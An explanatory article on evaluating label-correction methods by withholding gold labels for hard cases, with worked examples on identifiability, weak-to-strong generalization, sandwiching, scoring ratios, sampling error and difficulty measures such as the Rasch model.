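# Testing Label Correction on Hard Cases by Hiding Known Answers

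## Weak labels, trusted labels and the missing hard cases

Supervised machine learning trains a model to predict labels from labelled cases, such as images with diagnoses or questions with answers, so errors in the labels can become errors in the model. Label correction deals with these errors by changing doubtful labels, giving them less weight, dropping them, or adjusting the training loss (the number that training minimizes) to allow for expected errors. All of these methods require some idea of where the errors are. That usually comes from a small number of cases that someone reliable has checked, and these are often the easy ones.

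Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, have little time to label images. For *NuCLS*, Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022) therefore recruited 32 non-pathologists, mostly medical students and graduates, to mark and classify cell nuclei in slides of breast cancer. Seven pathologists labelled a limited number of the same image areas. The project collected more than 220,000 annotations. In this example, the non-pathologists' labels are weak labels, meaning labels from an unreliable source, and each non-pathologist is a weak labeller. The pathologists' labels are gold labels, meaning labels taken to be correct for the purpose at hand. The trusted set is the small set of cases whose gold labels a correction method may use. The obvious plan is to compare the two groups' labels on the trusted set, learn what mistakes the non-pathologists make, and allow for those mistakes everywhere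 else.

The students labelled rare cell types less accurately than common ones. Amgad and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a true member of a class ranks above a non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The students' labels scored 0.93 when every nucleus counted equally, but 0.75 when every cell type counted equally. Checking only the common types would therefore make the students look much more accurate than they were. Error rates also change over time. In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures* (Nagy, Marterer and colleagues, 2022), students marked fractures on 7,000 X-rays while radiologists reviewed their mistakes. In ten days, the students' detection score, which penalises both missed fractures and false alarms, rose from 0.61 to 0.97.

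A weak labeller's error channel is the set of probabilities that it turns each true label into each reported label. For a yes/no question, the channel has two numbers, the chance that a true yes is reported as no and the chance that a true no is reported as yes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimated the channel from a trusted set and built it into the training loss. This worked very well in one experiment, where they flipped labels in a standard collection of small photographs and trusted 5% of the cases. Correction cut the error, averaged over all strengths of corruption, from about 53% to about 7%. But the method assumes that the trusted cases come from the same distribution as all the others, which Hendrycks and colleagues ensured by sampling them from the same dataset.

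Gold labels can also be uncertain. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) set the gold labels for 3,152 images of bowel polyps by a majority vote of seven pathologists. The vote was four to three on about one image in six.

### Why the checked cases tend to be easy

Part of the reason is that hard cases cost more to label, since a specialist takes longer on them and still gives a less reliable answer. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), people who have or are studying for physics PhDs can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised problems, even though the problems have objective answers. A fixed budget for gold labels therefore buys more labels, and more reliable ones, when it is spent on easy cases.

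Some studies filter out cases on which experts disagree. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, planned to test a system for eye diseases against a panel of five senior doctors, at least three of whom had to agree. Patients without a consensus would return for further examination, and the study would exclude anyone who still had no definite diagnosis after three months. This rule is sensible for scoring a diagnostic system, which requires a correct answer to compare against, but it also removes the patients the doctors found hardest to diagnose. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models assign responsibility and blame, dropped 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had labelled them differently. The broad make-up of the dataset hardly changed, but the experts agreed on every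 remaining question.

For the hardest questions, gold labels are scarce even when people set out to collect them. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to challenge the best AI models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, could confirm only 668 as released. Another 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remained uncertain after review, for reasons including unresolved disagreement among experts.

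Trusted labels don't always leave out the hard cases. A project could send its specialists to those cases first. A panel of seven voting on a yes/no question also always reaches a majority, so Wei and colleagues have a gold label for every image, including the ones that split the panel. But the labels for those images deserve the least trust. Getting both coverage and reliability on hard cases is expensive, and sometimes impossible.

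### When the model is more capable than the labeller

The gap matters more when the weak labeller supervises a model that could outperform it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a large language model, the strong model, on weak labels from a much smaller one. This was an analogy for people supervising future AI systems whose work they can no longer judge reliably. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the distance between the small model's performance and what GPT-4 reached with correct labels. When predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of that distance.

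A strong model can end up better than the labels it learned from, but it also picks up some of the labeller's errors. The strong models agreed with their weak labellers more often than the weak labellers were right. Burns and colleagues note that one natural pattern is for weak labellers to do well on easy cases and badly on hard ones, and that a strong model can learn to copy errors that follow a pattern. Larger models copied fewer errors, which is encouraging. This may not hold when people provide the labels, since future models will probably be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's.

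Label correction is meant to improve on training with the raw weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, estimates the probability that each weak label is correct without using the true answer. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments on open models, concluded that even good generalisation needs to be verified against a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. The trusted set doesn't provide that signal for the hard cases, so it can't be used to check whether the estimates are right there.

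### Missing support and identifiability

The support of a distribution is the set of values with non-zero probability. In label correction, support is missing when there are no trusted cases in a region where the method applies its correction. For example, if only easy cases have trusted labels, the trusted set has no support among the hard ones.

Medical statisticians meet this problem when they compare a new treatment with records of patients who had an old one. If the records contain no patients of some kind, *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes the model as "guessing". A rare kind of patient may be missing from a small sample by chance, in which case a larger sample will probably include some. But if a rule excluded those patients, collecting more data under the same rule won't help. A trusted set that admits only cases experts agree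 on has this second kind of gap. One can still fit a model where there are data and extend it to where there are none, but *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) warns that such extrapolation is hard to diagnose and that even a slight misfit to the available data can produce poor predictions beyond them.

A related idea is identifiability, which means that the available data determine a quantity, so that no two different values fit the data equally well. If θ stands for the unknown quantities and p(X; θ) for the distribution of the data they produce, the model is identifiable when p(X; θ) = p(X; θ′) implies θ = θ′. Where support is missing, a quantity can still be identifiable, but only under an assumption strong enough to make up for the missing data.

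Weak labels have an identifiability problem even if difficulty is ignored. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example with three classes, in which a case's weak label is the first class 25% of the time, the second 45% and the third 30%. Under one error channel, these frequencies imply a 59% chance that the second class is the true one, and under another, a 70% chance. Both channels reproduce the weak-label frequencies exactly, so one weak label per case cannot show which channel is right, however many cases there are.

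### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose both problems occur in a set of 10,000 yes/no cases, of which 7,000 are easy and 3,000 are hard. In each group, half the true answers are yes. A weak labeller has labelled every case, but gold labels exist only for the easy ones. Comparing the two sets of labels shows that the weak labels are wrong on 5% of the easy cases.

In world A the weak labeller also errs on 5% of the hard cases, while in world B it errs on 40% of them. The errors are symmetric in both worlds, so the labeller turns a true yes into a no as often as it turns a true no into a yes.

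| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels on easy cases | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Weak errors on easy cases | 350 | 350 |
| Weak "yes" labels on hard cases | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Weak "no" labels on hard cases | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Weak errors on hard cases (not observable) | 150 | 1,200 |
| Chance that a weak label on a hard case is right (not observable) | 95% | 60% |

The rate of weak yeses gives nothing away. If p is the share of true yeses and e the error rate, the share of weak yeses is

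w = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

and when p is one half, w is one half whatever e is. The match can even be complete. Imagine a single file with 10,000 images, all the weak labels and the 7,000 gold labels. In world A, 75 of the weak yeses and 75 of the weak noes on hard cases are wrong; in world B, 600 of each. Either way there are 1,500 true yeses among the hard cases. The file is the same line by line, and the worlds differ only in the true answers to the hard cases, which the file does not contain.

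But the right correction is very different in the two worlds. In world A, training should leave the hard labels mostly alone. In world B, a weak label on a hard case is only somewhat better than a coin toss, so training should discount it heavily. A method that applies the 5% error rate from the easy cases to the hard ones is right in world A, but in world B it corrects for 150 errors when there are 1,200.

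Distrusting the weak labels too much also causes errors. Suppose 58% of the weak labels in a group of similar hard cases are yes, and the labeller errs at the same rate throughout the group. Solving the equation above for p, the true share of yeses, gives p = (w − e)/(1 − 2e). This is 59% with world A's error rate and 90% with world B's. Someone who applies world B's correction in world A will be very confident about a group that is actually mixed.

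### What could tell the worlds apart

The simplest remedy is to get a few gold labels on hard cases. In a random sample of 30 hard cases, we would expect one or two errors in the weak labels in world A and 12 in world B. Since so few labels can tell the two worlds apart, collecting them is worth doing whenever possible, but sometimes nobody can supply them.

More weak labels can also help. Nguyen and colleagues show that C classes require at least 2C − 1 weak labels per case, or three for a yes/no question. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) shows that three independent labels are both necessary and sufficient when error rates vary from case to case. In the example, three independent labels on a hard case would all agree about 86% of the time in world A and 28% of the time in world B. One must also assume that the labellers are right more often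 than wrong, because an error rate of 95% gives the same pattern of agreement as one of 5%. Independence is the less safe assumption, because students who took the same course may all be misled by the same image and agree on the wrong label.

Other approaches add an assumption about how errors behave. A constant error channel for K classes has K² numbers. If the channel varies with the case, each number becomes a function of the whole image, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains. That paper proposes adding a confidence score for each label, which would distinguish the worlds if labellers can tell when a case is too hard for them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, instead assume that similar cases have similar error channels. This seems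 reasonable for hard cases that closely resemble easy ones, but much less so for the rest. A strong model's answers might also help if its accuracy on easy cases carries over to hard ones.

Each of these assumptions may be true, but we can check them only on the easy cases, and we need to know whether they hold on the hard ones.

### Creating the gap on purpose

A researcher can, however, check them on other data. The researcher takes a dataset with gold labels throughout, hides the gold labels of the hardest cases, and gives the correction method only what it would have in a real application: weak labels everywhere and gold labels on the easy cases. The hardest cases form the hidden set, and their gold labels stay hidden until scoring. With the polyp images, for example, one could hide the gold label of every image on which the pathologists split four to three, although those labels are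 themselves doubtful.

Earlier work contains much of this idea. Burns and colleagues point out that correct labels will not exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate, and that they use correct labels today only for scientific and evaluation purposes. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), people supervise a model on easy tasks, where their supervision is reliable, and then evaluate it on hard ones. A test of label correction adds weak labels for the hard cases and measures how well the method corrects them. In the example of the 10,000 cases, revealing the hidden answers would show whether the weak labeller had made 150 errors or 1,200, and how many the correction had fixed.

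## How the test is run and scored

The example is again the 10,000 yes/no cases from earlier, but now the researcher also has the true answers to the 3,000 hard ones. All numbers in the example are invented for illustration.

### The procedure

The researcher first gives each case a difficulty score, which ranks the cases from easy to hard. The score might be a school grade or the amount of disagreement among annotators, and the choice affects what the test measures. The researcher then picks a cut point and hides the gold labels of all cases that score above it. In the example, this leaves 7,000 cases in the trusted set and 3,000 in the hidden set.

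The test can also leave a gap between the easy and hard cases. For some of its difficulty measures, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* counts cases below the 30th percentile as easy and cases above the 70th as hard, and leaves out the middle. This makes the test more demanding because the correction method has to generalize further from the easy cases. A single cutoff is closer to an application where people have checked every case they could.

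Related cases should go in the same set, either trusted or hidden. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into yes/no items, one for each candidate answer, and always kept items from the same question together when they split their data. Otherwise, a gold label in the trusted set could reveal one in the hidden set, because if answer A is correct, answer B must be wrong.

The weak labeller then labels every case, easy and hard. A small model used as the weak labeller needs some training first. Burns and colleagues trained theirs on gold labels for half of the data and used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels, so it never labelled a case whose answer it had seen. When the test hides the answers to hard cases, the tester must also decide whether the small model may train on hard cases from its own half. If it does, the weak labels will reflect some knowledge from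 gold labels on hard cases. A small model that stands in for people who never had such labels should train only on easy cases.

The researcher then fits the correction method, which may use all the cases, all the weak labels, and the gold labels in the trusted set. The same limits apply to tuning any setting, such as a confidence threshold or the length of training. Even a leak that affects only when training stops can matter. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models copied more of the weak labeller's errors when they trained for too long, so stopping early helped. On language tasks, choosing the stopping point with gold labels raised the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with choosing it with weak labels. Burns and colleagues call this use of gold labels cheating and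 don't count it as a valid method.

After fitting the method, the researcher freezes it by saving the code, the settings and every corrected label. No one opens the hidden set before this point. Ideally, the researcher opens it only once, because each further look lets the answers influence the method.

| | May use | May not use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labeller | The cases, and whatever it learned beforehand | Gold labels for any case it labels |
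| Correction method, and the people who tune it | All cases, all weak labels, gold labels in the trusted set | Gold labels in the hidden set |
| Strong model | All cases, corrected labels, gold labels in the trusted set | Gold labels in the hidden set, except in the separate run that sets the gold ceiling |
| Scorer | The frozen output and the hidden gold labels | Any way of passing results back before the freeze |

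### Sandwiching

The rule that answers are used only for scoring has a precedent in AI safety research. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, asked how people could get good medical advice from a language model that has read a great deal of medicine but doesn't reliably use it. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and experts who are more capable. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' supervision. For example, people who can't program might try to train a model to write code. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's strict version of the rule, in which the experts take no part in training and none of their data is used for it.

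In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, without using any input from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts then judge the result against a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the strategy and repeat the exercise. The aim is to find a strategy that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because on a superhuman task, where no available human can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, there would be no experts to run the outer loop.

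A test with hidden gold labels uses recorded answers in place of the experts. Bowman and colleagues also did this in their first experiment, which used two existing sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. They answered 75% of the MMLU questions correctly when they could talk to a language model, compared with 57% on their own and 66% for the model at its best. On QuALITY, they scored 77% with the model and 49% on their own, and the model's best score was 67%.

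Bowman and colleagues' experiment departed from the protocol by showing participants the correct answer after each question. They wanted participants to learn which strategies worked, and thought the questions were too varied for the answers to teach much about the subject matter. Consistent with this, accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But participants could still use the feedback to learn when to trust the model, and people supervising a superhuman task would not have that feedback.

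The test of label correction also differs from strict sandwiching in that the correction method has gold labels for the easy cases, while the non-experts in sandwiching receive no expert answers. These labels could help greatly on the hard cases, or they could mislead the method, as the 5% error rate did in world B.

### What to compare the result with

If the corrected labels are right on two thirds of the hidden cases, that is an improvement only if the uncorrected weak labels were right on fewer of them. Another useful comparison is with the strong model's answers before any training. If these are more accurate than the corrected labels, one could have skipped the correction and used them as the labels.

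The gold ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on gold labels for the hard cases, and it indicates how well the model could have done with better labels. Because this model trains on the hidden answers, testing it on the same cases would partly measure memory. The researcher should therefore set aside extra hard cases at the start, say 1,000, and use them only to test trained models.

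Whoever runs the test must also choose how many gold labels to give the ceiling run. *Trust Functions* keeps only the weak labels it rates most reliable and trains the ceiling run on the same number of gold labels, so the gap between the two runs reflects the quality of the labels rather than their quantity. A ceiling run with gold labels for all the cases would usually score higher, and the gap would then also include the loss from dropping cases.

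Neither comparison explains why a correction falls short. Hiding the hard cases' labels reduces the number of gold labels from 10,000 to 7,000 and removes every gold label from one region of the data. A method might do badly simply because it has fewer labels. To separate the two effects, the random-withholding control repeats the test with the same weak labels but hides 3,000 gold labels at random. The trusted set still has 7,000 cases, but about 2,100 of them are now hard.

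Both versions must be scored on hard cases. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying how models perform when test data differ from training data, explains why with an example about detecting wheat heads in photographs. Suppose a model trained on European fields does worse on North American ones. The change of continent may be the cause, or wheat may grow more densely in the North American fields, which would make the heads harder for any model to pick out. Comparing the model's scores on the two regions can't show which explanation is right. Where the data allow it, *WILDS* therefore trains a second model on a mixture of both regions, keeps the training set about the same size, and tests both models on the same North American images.

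When the control hides 3,000 labels at random, only about 900 of them belong to hard cases, so the method has already seen the answers to the other 2,100 hard cases. Scoring it on all 3,000 hard cases would greatly inflate its score. One solution is to compare the two versions only on the 900 or so hard cases hidden in both. Another is to run the control four times, hiding a different random 3,000 labels each time, with some overlap in the last run so that every case is hidden at least once. Each hard case is then scored in a run where its label was hidden.

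Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on chess puzzles, though with gold labels throughout. Each puzzle has a rating that reflects how hard people find it. They trained models on either 50,000 easy puzzles or 50,000 puzzles of all difficulties, and tested the models on puzzles rated above 2000. They tried several rating cutoffs for "easy", and the lowest left only 25,000 puzzles to train on. Training on easy puzzles improved the average score across all test puzzles, but on the hard ones the models did about as well as they had without training, or slightly worse. Hard puzzles therefore needed a separate score, because the average alone would have suggested that the training worked.

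### Scoring the labels

The weak labels are correct on 1,800 of the 3,000 hidden cases, or 60%. The correction changes 700 of the 3,000 labels. It fixes 450 wrong labels and replaces 250 correct labels with wrong ones, so 2,000 are correct afterward and accuracy rises to 66.7%.

Repairs and damage are worth reporting separately, because the same net gain of 200 could come from 200 repairs and no damage. Here the method repaired 37.5% of the 1,200 wrong labels and damaged 14% of the 1,800 right ones. Changing 700 labels at random would have repaired about 280 and damaged about 420, so the method is clearly better than chance at finding errors on the hard cases. With more than two classes, a method can also replace one wrong label with another.

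Suppose the random-withholding control reaches 80% on the same cases. Then the lack of hard cases in the trusted set lowers the score by 80 − 66.7 = 13.3 points. The correction achieved a third of the improvement that the control achieved with the same number of gold labels spread over all difficulties. If the control had also stopped at 67%, the lack of hard cases would not be the problem. The method might be faulty, or the task might need more gold labels. If both had reached 80%, the method would have extrapolated successfully, at least on this dataset.

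An average over the hidden set can conceal a change of direction. Suppose we divide the 3,000 cases into three equal bands by difficulty score:

| Band | Weak labels right | Repaired | Damaged | Corrected labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut point | 700 | 220 | 70 | 850 |
| Middle | 600 | 160 | 80 | 680 |
| Hardest | 500 | 70 | 100 | 470 |
| All hidden cases | 1,800 | 450 | 250 | 2,000 |

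The correction works well on cases only a little harder than the trusted ones, but does harm on the hardest. Anyone using the method on cases beyond the hardest band should give that band's result more weight than the average. This pattern also occurs in practice. In the chess experiment, models trained on easy puzzles generally beat their untrained versions on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but did worse than the untrained versions on the hardest puzzles.

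### Confidence and abstention

Many correction methods attach a probability to each label. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels marked 80% are right. A method can be well calibrated on the trusted set but badly calibrated beyond it. Suppose it learned from the easy cases that labels are 95% reliable, and so marks the corrected hard labels 95%. If only 66.7% of them are right, it is overconfident by about 28 percentage points. Any later step that relies on these probabilities, such as giving confident labels more weight in training, will then go wrong too.

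Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting answers into five groups by stated confidence and averaging the groups' differences between confidence and accuracy. On QuALITY, the model's help reduced people's calibration error from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, it raised the error from 6 points to 12, even though accuracy improved by 18 points. When participants jointly gave an MMLU answer the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A correction could likewise improve the labels while making it harder to tell which ones to trust.

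Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. It penalises both poor calibration and probabilities that fail to separate right labels from wrong ones. If 66.7% of the corrected labels were right, a method that gave every one of them a probability of 66.7% would be perfectly calibrated on average but would not help in choosing among them.

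Some methods abstain, meaning that they drop labels they rate as unreliable. Suppose a method keeps half of the 3,000 corrected labels and 1,200 of those 1,500 are right. Accuracy is then 80% on the kept labels, compared with 66.7% on all 3,000, but dropping labels hasn't improved any of them, and the dropped half is only 53% accurate. The results should therefore include both the share of labels kept and their accuracy in each difficulty band, because the method could reach 80% by keeping mostly cases just above the cut point.

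*Trust Functions* measures the accuracy of the kept labels, which it calls "purity", and how well the trust scores rank right labels above wrong ones. Purity also depends on how many labels were right to begin with and how many the method keeps, so low purity doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is poor. On two sets of mathematical problems, with different weak labellers, the chance that a right label ranked above a wrong one was almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.84, but purity was 69% on one and 95% on the other.

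The ability to rank labels may not carry over to harder cases. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a strong model to predict which questions it could answer, so that it would use weak labels only for the others. When the predictor was trained on school mathematics problems, it ranked an answerable mathematics problem above an unanswerable one 69% of the time. When it was trained on school science questions instead, it did so 48% of the time, no better than guessing. On another set of science questions, the figure fell only from 92% to 89%. The mathematics problems were harder for the model than the science questions, but they were also a different subject, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

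Dropping labels also leaves less to train on. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of cases in each class where the weak labeller was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were right. Whether abstention is worthwhile therefore depends on the model trained on the remaining labels, so that model is scored next.

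### Scoring the trained model

Better labels don't always produce a better model. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear models that minimise squared error. Such a model can reproduce only some patterns, so it learns the label errors that fit those patterns and filters out the rest. In one example, the weak labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the model trained on their labels ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The result depends on whether the larger part of the labellers' error is of a kind the model can learn. The theorem doesn't cover large language models, which are not linear, but strong models do copy some errors more readily than others, and scoring only the labels would miss this.

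To score the trained model, researchers usually ask how much of the distance between some baseline and the gold ceiling it has covered. The published measures differ mainly in the baseline. Burns and colleagues use performance gap recovered, or PGR, which starts from the weak labeller:

PGR = (trained model − weak labeller) / (gold ceiling − weak labeller)

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* starts from the strong model without any training on the task. Its measure is supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

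SGR = (trained on easy cases − untrained) / (trained on hard cases − untrained)

All three performances in this formula are on hard test cases, and in the original experiments the training labels were gold labels. The Recovery ratio in *Trust Functions* also starts from the untrained strong model, but applies to training on weak labels:

Recovery = (trained model − untrained) / (gold ceiling − untrained)

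In a test of label correction, SGR and Recovery amount to the same calculation when the model is trained on corrected labels.

Suppose that on hard test cases the weak labeller is right 60% of the time, the untrained strong model 72%, the strong model trained on corrected labels 76%, and the gold ceiling 90%. Then

PGR = (76 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 53%

Recovery = (76 − 72) / (90 − 72) = 22%.

Both are correct, but they measure different things. PGR compares the trained model with its weak labeller, which matters to someone who would otherwise rely on the weak labeller. Recovery measures the benefit of training on the corrected labels. In this example, the strong model would have had a PGR of 40% without any training, because it was already 12 points better than the weak labeller.

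Results in *Trust Functions* show how much recovery and PGR can differ with real models. In one experiment on general knowledge questions, the weak labeller scored 52.6% and the strong model scored 79.4% before training. The strong model scored 86.0% after training on a random selection of weak labels, and 87.0% after training on gold labels. Recovery was 87%, while PGR would be 97%, and would already have been 78% before training. On the chess puzzles of Burns and colleagues, some strong models did worse after training on labels from much weaker models than they had done untrained. Recovery is negative in such cases, but PGR can still be positive.

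Measuring the benefit of the correction itself requires another run with the uncorrected weak labels, since neither ratio isolates it. If the strong model reaches 74% with those labels, the correction accounts for 2 of the 4 points gained in training. It raises recovery from 11% to 22% and PGR from 47% to 53%. The labels can also improve without the model improving, or the reverse, which is another reason to publish both sets of scores.

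The ratios can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Lang and colleagues report a PGR of −11% on a set of yes/no reading questions, where the strong model scored 62.2% and the weak labeller 64.9%. The strong model had trained with an extra loss term that rewards confidence in its own answers. The same technique raised PGR from 46% to 61% on science questions. *Trust Functions* reports a Recovery of 114% for a small model that reached 50.5% with filtered weak labels and 49.6% with gold labels. One explanation the paper offers is that the filter favours easier cases, from which a model can learn more at first. The gold ceiling is therefore a reference point that models trained on other data can exceed.

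### Sampling error

The hidden set is a sample, and another sample of equally hard cases would give a somewhat different score. If the cases are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n cases is

√(a(1 − a) / n).

At 66.7% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 points with 3,000 hidden cases, but about 3.3 points with 200. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so with 200 cases it would run from about 60% to 73%. Test sets of this size are common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. Splitting 200 hidden cases into three difficulty bands would raise the standard error to almost 6 points in each band, so it is hard to tell from a small hidden set where a correction starts to fail.

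Comparing two systems question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, can be more precise than comparing their averages. In the example, the weak and corrected labels agree on most cases, and only the repairs and the damage contribute to the difference. With 200 hidden cases and the same rates of repair and damage, the gain of 6.7 points has a standard error of 3.4 points when calculated case by case. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 4.8 points. The gain is about two standard errors in the first calculation, which is roughly moderate evidence, and 1.4 in the second, which is very little evidence.

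Related cases reduce precision. Ten images from one patient provide less information than ten images from ten patients, and the same applies to several yes/no items made from one question. A clustered standard error accounts for the similarity within each group. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report when the same question is put to a model repeatedly.

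The recovery ratios are even less precise, because they divide one difference by another. With 200 test cases, the trained model's accuracy of 76% has a standard error of 3 points. If the true figure were 73%, Recovery would be 6%, and if it were 79%, Recovery would be 39%. Errors in the baseline and the ceiling add further uncertainty, and the closer those two are, the more any error is magnified. The four accuracies should therefore appear next to any ratio calculated from them.

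## Which cases count as hard

The difficulty score determines which gold labels the test hides, and so how far the correction method has to extrapolate. Researchers use many scores, which often rank the same questions very differently.

### Where the scores come from

School grade is one of the simplest difficulty scores. ARC, a collection of American school science questions, gives many of its questions a grade from 3 to 8. Grades can be coarse. The MMLU science questions have only two levels, high school and college. Experts can also rate the difficulty of each question directly, and ARC includes such ratings on a scale from 1 to 3. It has a separate scale for the kind of thinking a question requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim.

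If a problem has a written solution, one can count the reasoning steps to judge how hard it is. The problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, take between 2 and 11 steps. One can also measure the length of the question or answer in almost any dataset. A longer question may involve more ideas, but it may also just give the reader more help.

Other scores come from models. A model's loss on a question is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, so a high loss suggests a hard question. A researcher can also call a case hard when the weak labeller gets it wrong.

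A difficulty score that depends on the gold label can reveal the label. Suppose someone ranks yes/no questions by the length of the answer. "Yes" has three letters and "no" has two, so every yes counts as harder than every no. The correction method can see which cases lack gold labels, and could infer the hidden answers from that alone. Loss and the weak labeller's failures also carry clues to the label, though less obvious ones, while school grades do not.

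### The Rasch model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate difficulty from a record of who answered what correctly. The simplest is the Rasch model, which *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) uses to estimate the difficulty of reading questions. Each test taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

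P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

A test taker with ability θ = 1 has an 18% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty b = 2.5, because θ − b = −1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 0.22 / 1.22 is about 0.18. The same person has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 73% chance on one of difficulty 0.

Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the recorded answers. This takes a fair amount of data. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025) estimated difficulties from the answers of 4,874 students, counting only each student's first attempt and dropping questions with fewer than 100 responses.

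If everyone answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a count of wrong answers. The model is more useful when different people answer different questions. A question that half of a strong class gets wrong is harder than one that half of a weak class gets wrong, and the model accounts for this by estimating each person's ability.

The test takers can also be AI models. *Easy2Hard-Bench* combines the records of people and language models, using item response theory and Glicko-2, a rating system for competitive games.

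### Training on what people find easy

In 2024, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested seven hardness scores in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*: school grade, expert rating, type of thinking, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and loss. The loss came from four models with around 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the study's main model. The questions came from ARC, the science and maths parts of MMLU, GSM8K, and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts. Not every score was available for every dataset.

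For each score, Hase and colleagues gave a model either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions only. The main model was Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023. In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In other experiments, they used 160 examples to adjust the model or a small classifier on top of it.

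They reported the supervision gap recovered, the share of the gain from hard examples that easy examples also provide.

| Questions | Score | Easy | Hard | Share recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Type of thinking | 1–2 | 4–5 | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU | School level | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
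| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% | 19% to 139% |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% | −21% to 165% |

The study's best-known result is that easy data recovers 70–100% of the gain, but that is the range of the central estimates. The estimates are precise only for some of the ARC scores, and the StrategyQA results are compatible with no recovery.

The share also fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, high school examples recovered 97% of the gain, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. So someone who hides only the next level up will get a much better result than someone who hides cases several levels up.

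### Training on what models find easy

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They used the Rasch model to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on recorded answers from 4,354 to 5,870 language models per dataset on a public leaderboard. The datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MATH (competition problems), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries).

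The study divided each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one bin, and tested it on the other nine. It repeated this for every bin with seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and measured how much each model's accuracy changed from before this training.

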